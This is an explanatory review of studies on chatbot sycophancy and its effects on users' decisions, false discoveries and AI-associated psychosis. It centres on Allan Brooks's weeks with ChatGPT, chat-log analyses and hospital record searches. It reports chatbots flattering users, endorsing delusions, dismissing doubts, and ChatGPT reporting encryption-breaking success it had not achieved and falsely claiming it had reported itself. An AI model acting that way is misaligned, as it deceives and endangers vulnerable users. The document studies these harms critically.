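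Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide immediately, talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talk to one that was also told to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Each person experienced all three conditions over the ten decisions.

The main measure was the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without AI, those who had leaned toward a higher number (such as more jobs or a larger gift) chose numbers about 1.03 standard deviations above those who had leaned toward a lower one. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, whereas it should have widened the gap if flattery entrenches people. The two sides moved by roughly equal amounts.

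The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions, though only 10 of these changes were statistically significant even by a lenient standard. It widened by a nearly significant amount in only one decision, about how much to pay for coffee. Some of the average narrowing may be an artefact, because three of the decisions offered only two options. When most people on each side already choose the option they lean towards, random noise alone will narrow the gap. When the researchers replaced those choices with ratings of certainty, the average narrowing fell to 0.13 standard deviations.

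The chatbot with the additional instruction was more one-sided, with about 77% of the considerations it raised supporting the person's leaning, compared with 62% for the ordinary chatbot. It also removed the benefit, because the gap was only 0.03 standard deviations narrower than without AI, which could easily be chance. Greater sycophancy therefore made people's choices more divided than ordinary AI advice did, but no more divided than with no chatbot.

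Conlon and Schwardmann described the study to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to assume the chatbot was sycophantic and predict the result. About 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart, and only 10% predicted a narrowing at least as large as the one that occurred.

### Why would a sycophantic chatbot moderate people's choices?

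Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that an ordinary chatbot flatters people but also tells them useful things. For example, when one participant was leaning toward taking on more of the counting jobs, the chatbot agreed that this could increase their earnings, then warned that repetitive work often takes longer than people expect.

They suggest three reasons why the useful information might outweigh the flattery. People are more likely to have overlooked arguments against the view they lean toward, so those arguments carry more weight when the chatbot raises them. A little validation may make people more willing to listen to the rest of what the chatbot says. And people may discount the chatbot's enthusiasm, as an employer discounts good grades from a school where everyone gets an A.

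In decisions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The share of supporting arguments it gave predicted how much the gap narrowed better than its agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Together with Rathje's third experiment and Cheng's test of tone, these results are fairly consistent evidence that a chatbot influences judgement more through the points it selects than through the warmth of its tone.

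The researchers also checked rival explanations. The results don't fit the idea that obvious flattery made people suspicious and drove them the other way, because the more sycophantic chatbot should then have narrowed the gap further, and it did the reverse. Extra thinking time can't explain why the content of the conversation mattered, and the effect was no larger in tasks where people deliberated longer. Random noise would not have made answers more accurate. However, the experiment did not separate the three reasons Conlon and Schwardmann propose. Participants did not list the arguments they already knew before the chat, which would be the obvious way to test the first reason.

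The more sycophantic chatbot raised people's certainty more than the ordinary one did but reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not significant in every analysis. This result appears in a footnote, but it deserves more attention because someone who used her confidence to judge how much the conversation had helped would probably have preferred the less helpful chatbot.

### Reconciling the results

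The experiments conflict less when the comparison groups stand side by side.

| Experiment | What the chatbot did | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Validated on instruction | Chat about pets | More extreme and more certain |
| Rathje and colleagues | Behaved normally | Chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity |
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsed the user's conduct | Chatbot that disapproved | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends |
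| Bo and colleagues | Agreed with mistakes on instruction | Chatbot that corrected them | Mistakes persisted |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Behaved normally | No chat | Choices moved away from first leanings |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Built up confidence on instruction | No chat | No clear change |

Studies that compared an ordinary chatbot with no relevant advice did not find that it made views or choices more extreme. The harmful results come from studies that instructed the chatbot to flatter, compared it with a critical chatbot, or did both. The choice of comparison alone can change the conclusion. If Conlon and Schwardmann had left out the people who decided without AI, they could have reported that sycophancy polarises decisions, because the more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap by 0.18 standard deviations relative to the ordinary one.

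Comparing two chatbots shows what people lose when a developer makes one more flattering. To learn whether people are better off consulting a chatbot at all, a study has to compare using one with using none, because flattery can make advice worse but still better than no advice.

The difference between instructed and ordinary chatbots is the explanation with the most direct support, because Rathje's team and Conlon and Schwardmann each compared the two kinds in a single experiment. But it does not explain everything. Cheng's live chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, so ordinary levels of endorsement might still be harmful in a quarrel. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the live conversations with a group that received no advice.

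Opinions may also respond differently from decisions. People are often attached to political views they have held for years, and a quarrel affects whether they see themselves as decent, while few care much about how many counting jobs to accept. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral decisions, or between decisions with a right answer and matters of preference, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But few of their 30 decisions touched people's identity, and they acknowledge that flattery might have stronger effects on decisions that do. No experiment has tested the same people on both kinds of task with the same chatbot. This gap matters for creative work because a novel or a theory is often more closely tied to its author's identity than an investment is.

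What people would have thought of on their own might also explain the pattern, though this is conjecture. The participants in the decision study had just read about an unfamiliar problem, so even a one-sided conversation could tell them something new. Someone who has argued about gun control for years has probably heard the main points on each side. In a quarrel, people often miss how things looked to the other person, and Cheng's sycophantic replies tended to leave that out.

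Chatbots might instead draw everyone toward the same middle position. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) sets Cheng's results beside an argument by the Financial Times' data editor that AI tends to steer users toward mainstream consensus and expert judgement. Such a pull would narrow the gap between people who start on opposite sides. It would help most where the consensus is right, and might disadvantage someone with a good but unusual idea.

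All of these conversations were short. Conlon and Schwardmann's lasted at most four minutes, and Cheng's live chats had eight turns. The effect on decisions did not fade or reverse over the ten tasks, and people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leanings than less frequent users. This is mildly reassuring, but frequent users may differ from other people in many ways, and ten chats about unrelated problems differ from months spent on one theory.

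Longer use could also change the chatbot. MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that, in research from MIT and Penn State University, memory and user profiles often made models more agreeable over long conversations. A test that uses a new chatbot with no information about the participant would not capture this effect.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes the longest of these experiments, a three-week study with a representative sample of Americans. The study found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. This is evidence of an effect that builds up outside the chat, but it does not show whether people's ideas or judgements become less accurate. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy doubt that the case against sycophancy is settled and are running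 a multi-stage experiment on how people respond to different levels of it.

### Why flattering chatbots seem fair

Participants in Rathje's experiments rated the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side. Cheng's participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Flattery did more to convince participants that they were right, and to reduce their willingness to make amends, if they thought the model was more objective.

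Part of this is reasonable, because someone who is fairly sure of a view should expect a good judge to share it. Suppose the woman with the tool-lending app is 80% sure that it will succeed. She thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a good judge, which is right 90% of the time, or a useless one, which answers at random. A good judge would agree with her 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a useless one 50% of the time. Her confidence that the chatbot is a good judge should therefore rise from 50% to about 60% if it agrees with her, and fall to about 34% if it disagrees.

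A user misreads a chatbot's agreement when she overlooks the possibility that it agrees with everyone. A flatterer would always agree, so agreement is stronger evidence of flattery than of good judgement. The surer she is of her idea at the start, the more an honest objection will look like a fault in the chatbot.

Rehani and colleagues found that people can recognise flattery when researchers ask about it. But the question itself reveals what to look for. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes research by Sun and Wang in which people often recognised excessive praise, but found a chatbot more authentic when it quietly adjusted its position to theirs in a neutral tone. Greater trust need not change people's minds, however. Conlon and Schwardmann note that people's attitudes to self-driving cars stayed largely the same in that research.

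Users may also blame themselves for what the chatbot does. In interviews, some of Bo's students who had noticed a difference between the two chatbots attributed it to their own prompts. One thought the agreeable chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student had not asked open-ended questions, and another blamed a poor result on their own uninformed questions.

People can also trust a chatbot that doesn't simply agree with them. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots that reinforced people's opinions, opposed them, or presented a balanced view. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the reinforcing one, and 4.56 for the opposing one. Participants trusted the opposing chatbot significantly less than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Some participants complained that the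 opposing chatbot was rigid and inconsistent.

People seem to like flattery only up to a point. Cheng's participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones and were 13% more likely to say they would return. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who were choosing between moderate and heavy flattery, found heavy flattery less useful and less enjoyable. The differences were tiny, at 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale, but they suggest that developers could make chatbots somewhat less flattering without driving users away.

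Getting people to accept a direct correction is harder. One of Bo's students believed that a program could not be overfitting (learning the quirks of its training examples instead of a general pattern) because it used only six features. The corrective chatbot explained that the program was overfitting, but the student ignored the suggested fix, kept the original belief, and afterwards gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability.

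## How do people come to believe, with a chatbot's help, that they have made a great discovery?

Researchers cannot ethically flatter volunteers for weeks to see whether they become deluded, so most of the evidence on false discoveries comes from people who believed they had made a real one and later shared their chat logs. The logs cover weeks or months of conversation, but they can't show what the same people would have believed without a chatbot.

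### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over three weeks in May 2025. He wrote 90,000 words and received more than a million in reply. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a New York Times article republished by DT Next, draws on his full chat history. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) adds dates and further quotations.

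On 6 May, Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and then asked ChatGPT about the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, considers this the turning point. She said the replies had been fairly straightforward and accurate until then, but became flattering afterwards. Within 36 messages of his first question about pi, ChatGPT told Brooks that he had "just pierced the veil".

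Brooks and ChatGPT developed a theory called "chronoarithmics", in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT said the theory could solve problems in logistics, astronomy and quantum physics, and within three days it was talking about a patent. It then claimed to have used the theory to break the encryption that protects payments and private messages. By then, according to Fortune (2025), Brooks believed the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. He sent security agencies and cryptographers warnings that ChatGPT had drafted. Later the chatbot told him the theory could help him levitate objects and decode a message from aliens.

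The New York Times asked Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, whether the ideas had any merit. The formulas and programs did not persuade him. He said the work mixed the precise technical meanings of words with looser ones, which "raises red flags for a mathematician".

OpenAI withdrew the notoriously flattering April 2025 update to GPT-4o about a week before Brooks asked about pi, so the update can't explain the case on its own. Toner suspects that ChatGPT's new memory feature contributed, because it carried material from old chats into new ones. Brooks also had good reasons to trust the chatbot. He had used it for years for recipes, work emails and advice during his divorce, and felt it was always right.

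### Fifty requests for a reality check

Brooks had doubts from the first night and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. Futurism quotes one of these requests: "What are your thoughts on my ideas and be honest." He also asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy." When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, it listed famous people without formal degrees, including Leonardo da Vinci. These answers addressed Brooks's sanity and education, but neither was evidence for his theory that numbers change over time.

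On 13 May he asked whether the discovery existed only inside a role-playing loop. ChatGPT denied it and told him he was "deep in the woods of something real". This answer came from the same conversation that had produced the theory, so repeating the question could not give him an independent opinion.

Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT first wrote real programs to attack encryption, but when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. Brooks had no training in computer science and couldn't tell that this was false. Tao said that language models will often "just cheat" when asked to write code that verifies something, and that their long, orderly replies make this harder to notice.

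People outside the chat did not settle the matter either. Brooks sent screenshots to four old friends, whose enthusiasm encouraged him. Almost none of the experts he contacted replied, and ChatGPT told him they were silent because his findings were so serious. His older brother told him to snap out of it. When Brooks reported that his brother suspected mania and delusions of grandeur, ChatGPT sent a long message explaining why his brother thought so and why his brother was wrong, adding that "not everyone is ready to glimpse what's under the veil".

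### What broke the belief

Brooks took his theory to Google's Gemini while he still believed in it. Gemini replied that if chronoarithmics were viable, he would be a modern-day Einstein. Strictly speaking, this was not a judgement on whether the theory works. Brooks later realised that his prompts had been leading.

The experts' silence still bothered him, especially after he wrote to dozens of junior astronomers about the supposed alien message. On 24 May he opened a new chat with Gemini, described the work as a hypothetical case, and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that such a discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He spent about half an hour passing messages between Gemini and ChatGPT. ChatGPT's replies supported the theory at first, but later acknowledged that it was false.

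The New York Times gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from Brooks's original conversation and had them write the next reply. Both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined the conversation. The article attributes Gemini's earlier, sceptical verdict to its seeing the whole story at once, without the messages that had gradually built it up. Brooks's first attempt suggests that neutral wording mattered too. The newspaper's test was small and used one man's messages, but it suggests that how he presented the theory mattered more than which company's chatbot he asked.

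ChatGPT's confession was not very reliable either. It apologised at length and told Brooks that it had reported itself to OpenAI staff, which it could not do. By then Brooks no longer believed in the theory, so ChatGPT was also agreeing with him when it admitted the theory was false.

Clinicians disagree about what happened to Brooks. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. He disputes the role of cannabis, and his own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks now works for the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them, and is suing OpenAI. The company called his experience heartbreaking and said it would improve how ChatGPT responds to distress.

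Milton describes two other men in the group whose chatbots had praised their theories of physics. One had set out to build a caring digital assistant and came to believe he was close to a grand unified theory. He gave up the belief after programmers he had hired found nothing usable in his files. The other had a history of post-traumatic stress disorder and had started using ChatGPT for help with a compensation claim. He believed for months in his new account of the Big Bang.

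### Nineteen chat logs

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had. The logs came from a survey, the Human Line Project and referrals by journalists, and contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. After ChatGPT explained some physics incorrectly, one person came to believe in a way of seeing the future and decided to notify space agencies.

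The researchers read logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a claim that the chatbot is sentient. They couldn't label every message by hand, so they used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to score how well a code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, taking into account the three messages before it. They counted a message as fitting a code if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes.

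To test the model, three people judged 560 messages without seeing its answers. The model had flagged half of these messages, and the other half were chosen at random. The model's answers matched the majority's 77.9% of the time. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.566 between the model and the majority and 0.613 among the three people. The model was therefore almost as consistent with people as they were with each other, but it flagged too many messages. Among the 280 random messages, it flagged 49, while the majority flagged 25.

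The table shows the main rates, averaged across participants so that the heaviest users do not dominate. The last column shows how many of the test's flagged messages the human majority confirmed.

| What the message did | Share of messages | Flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
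| Chatbot restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot claimed that others admired the user | 3.6% | 0 of 2 |
| Chatbot dismissed counter-evidence | 2.7% | none in the test |

The 37.5% figure for grand significance is probably too high. If human raters would confirm only 4 in every 13 flags across all the logs, the true rate would be about 12%. Thirteen messages are too few for a firm estimate, and the raters often disagreed about this code. Even at 12%, the chatbot would have told users their ideas were momentous in about one of every eight replies. The evidence for frequent encouragement and claims of sentience is much stronger.

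The share of messages that endorsed delusions was nearly twice as high for the chatbots as for the users. This doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbots were more prone to making delusional claims, because a longer message has more room for one, and in Brooks's case ChatGPT wrote over ten times as many words as he did.

The sample also limits what we can conclude from these rates. Everyone in it had reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. They had no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily and came to no harm. Chatbots might praise those people just as often, in which case the praise would not explain why only some users spiral. The researchers also had no official diagnoses. We can't tell from the logs how common these spirals are or whether the chatbots caused them. In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds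 Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026), Jared Moore, who led the study, says that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

False discoveries are only one kind of delusion that people report. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts from people who had contacted the Human Line Project about themselves or someone close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts clearly described delusions. Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, but only 16 involved a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery. Belief that the AI was conscious was more common, with 47 cases.

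### From a passing remark to a discovery

While reading the logs, Moore and colleagues noticed that chatbots often combined several kinds of flattery in one reply. They did not count how often this happened, but Brooks's first conversations show how it works:

1. **The chatbot restates the idea.** Brooks said that mathematics seemed like a 2D approach to a 4D world. ChatGPT rephrased this as a deep tension between mathematics and physical reality.
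2. **It extends the idea.** ChatGPT added that mathematics deals in flat, perfect circles, while the universe has three dimensions, time, and perhaps others.
3. **It calls the user unusual.** As Brooks went on, ChatGPT told him he was saying what some of the most advanced thinkers were "only beginning to whisper".
4. **It announces large consequences.** ChatGPT called his idea about numbers and time "revolutionary" and said it could change the field.

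The second step may matter most in false discoveries, although this is an inference from the examples that the study didn't test. The chatbot adds new material but credits it to the user, whose next message builds on the extended version. After many rounds, the theory contains technical claims that the user didn't think of and can't check. Within days of making a casual remark about dimensions, Brooks had supposedly invented a method for breaking codes.

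According to Milton, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler also analyzed Brooks's chats, running OpenAI's own safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. The tools classed 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattering Brooks for being unique. These percentages come from automated labels for a single conversation, so they may be too high for the same reasons as the figure for grand significance.

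Mehta and colleagues used the logs of the same 19 people to study whether the chatbot only echoed the user. They compared a statistical model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user with one in which each influenced the other, and the second predicted the messages much better. In the second model, a user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply that faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the larger effect. This fits Brooks's account of a chatbot that kept a theory going while he repeatedly doubted it.

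### Counter-evidence and long conversations

The chatbots dismissed counter-evidence in only 2.7% of all their messages. Most of those messages probably had no counter-evidence to discuss, so the low rate doesn't show that the chatbots usually accepted it. To learn how chatbots handle objections, researchers would first have to count the objections. The 2.7% figure is also doubtful because the human raters confirmed no examples in the test.

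In one case, a participant showed the chatbot articles and comments from friends that cast doubt on its supposed sentience. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the participant that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. ChatGPT similarly told Brooks that experts weren't replying because his findings were so serious. Once a user accepts an explanation like this, silence and disagreement both seem to confirm the discovery.

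Moore and colleagues also measured how much longer a conversation continued after each kind of message, adjusting for how far along it already was. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Conversations also continued longer after messages that ascribed grand significance.

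Flattery and intimacy may keep people talking, but the data fit other explanations too. Someone who is already deeply involved may both talk for longer and prompt flattering or intimate replies from the chatbot. The analysis also did not adjust for differences between participants, so a few people who had long, romantic conversations could account for much of the pattern.

There is better evidence that long conversations change the chatbot's replies. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models real exchanges from 18 people who had experienced delusions, and varied how much of the earlier conversation each model could see. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, seeing an extra 100 messages raised the share of delusional replies by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the earlier replies had been delusional. The extra messages had no clear effect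 on sycophancy, so a chatbot can become more likely to endorse a false theory without becoming noticeably more flattering.

### Shared doctrines on forums

Brooks developed his theory mostly alone with ChatGPT, but other users have formed communities around similar ideas. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes what she found after looking through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites.

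In a typical case, someone announces that they have "awakened" an AI, usually GPT-4o, which takes on a lasting persona. The person largely stops posting about their earlier interests and instead posts long manifestos, mostly written by the AI, about spirals, recursion and consciousness. Some users call themselves and their AI a "dyad". They publish prompts, known as "seeds", that are supposed to awaken the same kind of persona for others. Lopez tried a few with GPT-5, and about half the time they produced something similar.

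Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April. She thinks an update to GPT-4o in late March was the main cause, but this is a guess from the timing, since she couldn't separate the update's effect from that of other changes or of users copying one another. Morrin and colleagues also found that the harms in their reports mostly began between April and September 2025, though they point out that this may only reflect the growing use of chatbots.

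Lopez found that psychosis was the exception and many cases were fairly benign. The people posting these manifestos were humbler than typical cranks and often added that they knew little about the subject. She saw the pattern most often among people who used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness or brain injury, or were interested in mysticism. These are impressions from public posts, and she did not compare the posters with other Reddit users. It is also hard to tell whether a poster believes a doctrine or is enjoying a role-play.

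Lopez's explanation is much more speculative than her observations. She argues that the personas act as agents with interests of their own, and that they become parasites when they spread by harming their users. A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, considers what the comparison with biological parasites would predict. But the posts Lopez describes could also have a simpler explanation, in which people share prompts that reliably produce mystical writing, the model adapts to what each user seems to want, and readers who like the result copy it. Lopez found some personas that opposed the spiral doctrine, and thought they were just mirroring their users. She was also unsure whether the personas share a coherent doctrine or only similar themes.

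Under either explanation, a shared doctrine can make a false discovery harder to doubt. Someone who sees dozens of strangers report the same revelation may take this as independent confirmation, even though many of them used the same model and some started from the same prompt.

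## How common is AI-reinforced psychosis, and does the chatbot cause it?

Clinicians disagreed about whether Allan Brooks had been psychotic. Before anyone can estimate how common AI-reinforced psychosis is, they have to decide what counts.

An overconfident belief is one that a person holds more firmly than the evidence justifies. If the woman with the tool-lending app is 95% sure that it will succeed, she is probably overconfident, but she may become less sure when she learns that three similar apps have failed. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds very strongly despite evidence against it, as Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* explains. Psychosis is a broader state of detachment from reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. A psychotic episode is a period spent in that state. Some episodes occur during mania, when people are unusually energetic,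 sleep little, talk fast and often make grand plans.

Some experiences are hard to classify. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* distinguishes questionable convictions from outright delusions, and also describes chatbot users who report a "spiritual awakening". These awakenings can be destabilising, but clinicians don't recognise them as mental illness.

### Why clinicians dispute the label

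Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, objects to the term "AI psychosis" because it implies that AI directly causes the psychosis, which may not be true. He prefers "AI-associated psychosis" (*Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, UCSF Magazine). The word "psychosis" may also be too broad, because the available accounts mention delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thought (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*).

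John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that people use the label whenever AI is involved at all, which obscures any cases where a chatbot did cause the illness. Most experts surveyed by the Society of Digital Psychiatry rejected AI psychosis as a separate diagnostic category, according to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, but the survey drew only 97 responses.

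Clinicians also have different impressions of how common the problem is. After reading the news, Torous expected a wave of patients, but it never came. But clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, which led them to search the hospital's records, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

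### Twenty-eight patients in Tennessee

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that search, which covered the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers looked for notes containing AI-related words, kept only patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes.

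The researchers found 73 relevant patients. Seventeen had used chatbots in neutral ways, such as looking for recipes. Another 28 had delusions that involved AI but no recorded chatbot use. The remaining 28 had used a chatbot in a way that seemed to make their psychosis worse, and the researchers called only these cases AI psychosis. These 28 make up 0.013% of all patients in the study, or about one in 7,700.

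Of these 28 people, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than among the neutral users (18%) or the patients with AI-related delusions but no recorded chatbot use (29%). Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. This is plausible, but clinicians may also ask more questions during a first episode, and so be more likely to record chatbot use.

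People in a first psychotic episode may have had another mental illness before it. Twenty-four of the 28 patients had a history of outpatient treatment, so at least 13 of the 17 in a first episode had one.

The researchers also classified the chatbot's role in each case, using four categories that Torous had proposed with Matthew Flathers, a computer scientist, and Spencer Roux, who contributed a patient's perspective.

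| Role | What the chatbot does | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Makes existing symptoms worse by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion, for example when someone believes it has supernatural powers | 6 |
| Catalyst | Sets off symptoms in somebody who was previously healthy | 3 |
| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
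| None of these | – | 1 |

Only the catalyst role matches what "AI psychosis" seems to mean. Torous calls it the truest form and thinks it is very rare. The three cases at Vanderbilt are consistent with that.

But the categories overlap. "Object" describes what a delusion is about, while "amplifier" and "catalyst" describe the chatbot's effect on the illness, so one chatbot could be both object and amplifier. Amplifiers are also hard to separate from catalysts. Torous describes amplifier cases as people with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. But the other categories together contain only ten patients, so at least seven of the 18 amplifier cases at Vanderbilt were first episodes. The researchers must have judged that these patients' symptoms had already begun when the chatbot made them worse, but a clinician's note may not reliably show whether they had.

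Bergson and colleagues found no cases in which the chatbot was a co-author, but this is weak evidence that chatbots seldom play this role. They had clinicians' notes but no chat logs, and recognising such a case requires seeing how the story developed from message to message. Torous's example of a co-author case is a man who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his plan.

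### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search in Denmark, led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. His team looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings in the September 2022 to June 2025 records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients, and the researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them.

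Delusions were the main problem in only 11 of the 38 cases. Problems in the other cases included suicidal thoughts or self-harm, eating disorders and mania. The notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, such as for company when they were lonely.

### Do the estimates agree?

The most widely quoted figure is that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives this estimate and also estimates that 0.01% of messages show such signs. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, convert the user figure to 560,000 people a week.

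Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013% of patients is less than a fifth of OpenAI's figure for users. They write that it "converges" with OpenAI's evidence, and it is close to OpenAI's figure for messages, but a percentage of messages can't confirm a percentage of patients.

| Source | Who the figure counts | Out of | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | Patients whose chatbot use seemed to worsen psychosis | Mental health patients | 40 months | 0.013% |
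| Denmark | Patients with delusions that a chatbot may have worsened | Psychiatric patients | 33 months | 0.02% |
| Denmark | Patients whom a chatbot may have harmed in any way | Psychiatric patients | 33 months | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users | One week | 0.07% |

The Danish figure for any harm is the same as OpenAI's only by coincidence. The Danish figure includes eating disorders and covers nearly three years in one region, while OpenAI's covers ChatGPT users over a single week.

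OpenAI also counts people whether or not ChatGPT contributed to their symptoms. Someone with long-standing schizophrenia could be included after mentioning a delusion, even if ChatGPT responded well. Since people had psychosis long before chatbots existed, the figure would be above zero even if ChatGPT were harmless.

A weekly figure can't easily be compared with one that covers several years. If 0.07% of users showed these signs each week, the yearly figure would be 0.07% if they were always the same people and about 3.6% if they were different people each week. The true figure is presumably between the two, but OpenAI did not say how often the same people reappear.

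False alarms could also make up much of the total. OpenAI says its system has to tolerate some of them to detect enough real cases. Suppose 2 in every 10,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system detects 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5 in every 10,000 of the rest. It would flag 6.6 users in 10,000, about 0.07%, and about three-quarters of them would be false alarms. These error rates are invented, because OpenAI published none for this estimate, but they show that a system must be very accurate to count something so rare.

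The hospital percentages depend heavily on which patients are included in the total. Most mental health patients don't have psychosis, so the rate among those who do must be higher than 0.013%. For example, if 5% of the Vanderbilt patients had a psychotic disorder, their rate would be about 0.26%.

The fairest comparison is between the Vanderbilt figure and the Danish figure for delusions. The two figures are fairly close, and both count psychiatric patients over roughly three years. But only the Vanderbilt study required a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, and its records ended ten months later, when more people were using chatbots.

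### What the records leave out

Both hospital figures probably underestimate how many patients had delusions that a chatbot reinforced, because a note mentions a chatbot only if somebody brings it up and the clinician thinks it worth recording. Only 0.2% of the Danish patients had a note containing one of the search terms, while roughly 25 to 50% of people in surveys summarised in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* had used chatbots for their mental health. Some of those surveys included only chatbot users, and many of the Danish notes date from before chatbots were common, but the gap is still very large.

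Østergaard believes his team saw only "the tip of the iceberg", and the records leave out everyone who never sought care. He also thinks staff have become more aware of chatbots, which would explain part of the rise in recorded cases. The records may therefore understate the size of the problem and overstate how fast it is growing.

The lack of chat logs lowers the count further. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, reports that some patients mention using a chatbot but not what they tell it. A clinician could then treat a grandiose delusion without learning that a chatbot had endorsed it.

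Missing information can also make chatbots' effects look stronger than they are. If nobody records a patient's drug use, earlier symptoms or family history, the patient appears to have been healthy before using the chatbot. The recorded number of cases involving chatbots is probably too low, but the proportion in which the chatbot seems to have started the illness could be too high.

### Trigger, aggravation or symptom?

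Chatbots might trigger psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. They might instead worsen an existing illness, or hasten one that would have developed anyway. Or people might use chatbots more because they are becoming ill. Sarma compares this to a patient with bipolar disorder whose frequent showers during manic episodes are an early sign of the mania, not its cause.

More than one explanation can apply to the same person. Olisaeloka and colleagues think a vulnerable person may be drawn to heavy chatbot use, which then worsens the underlying condition. Mehta and colleagues found that users and chatbots influenced each other, which fits this account.

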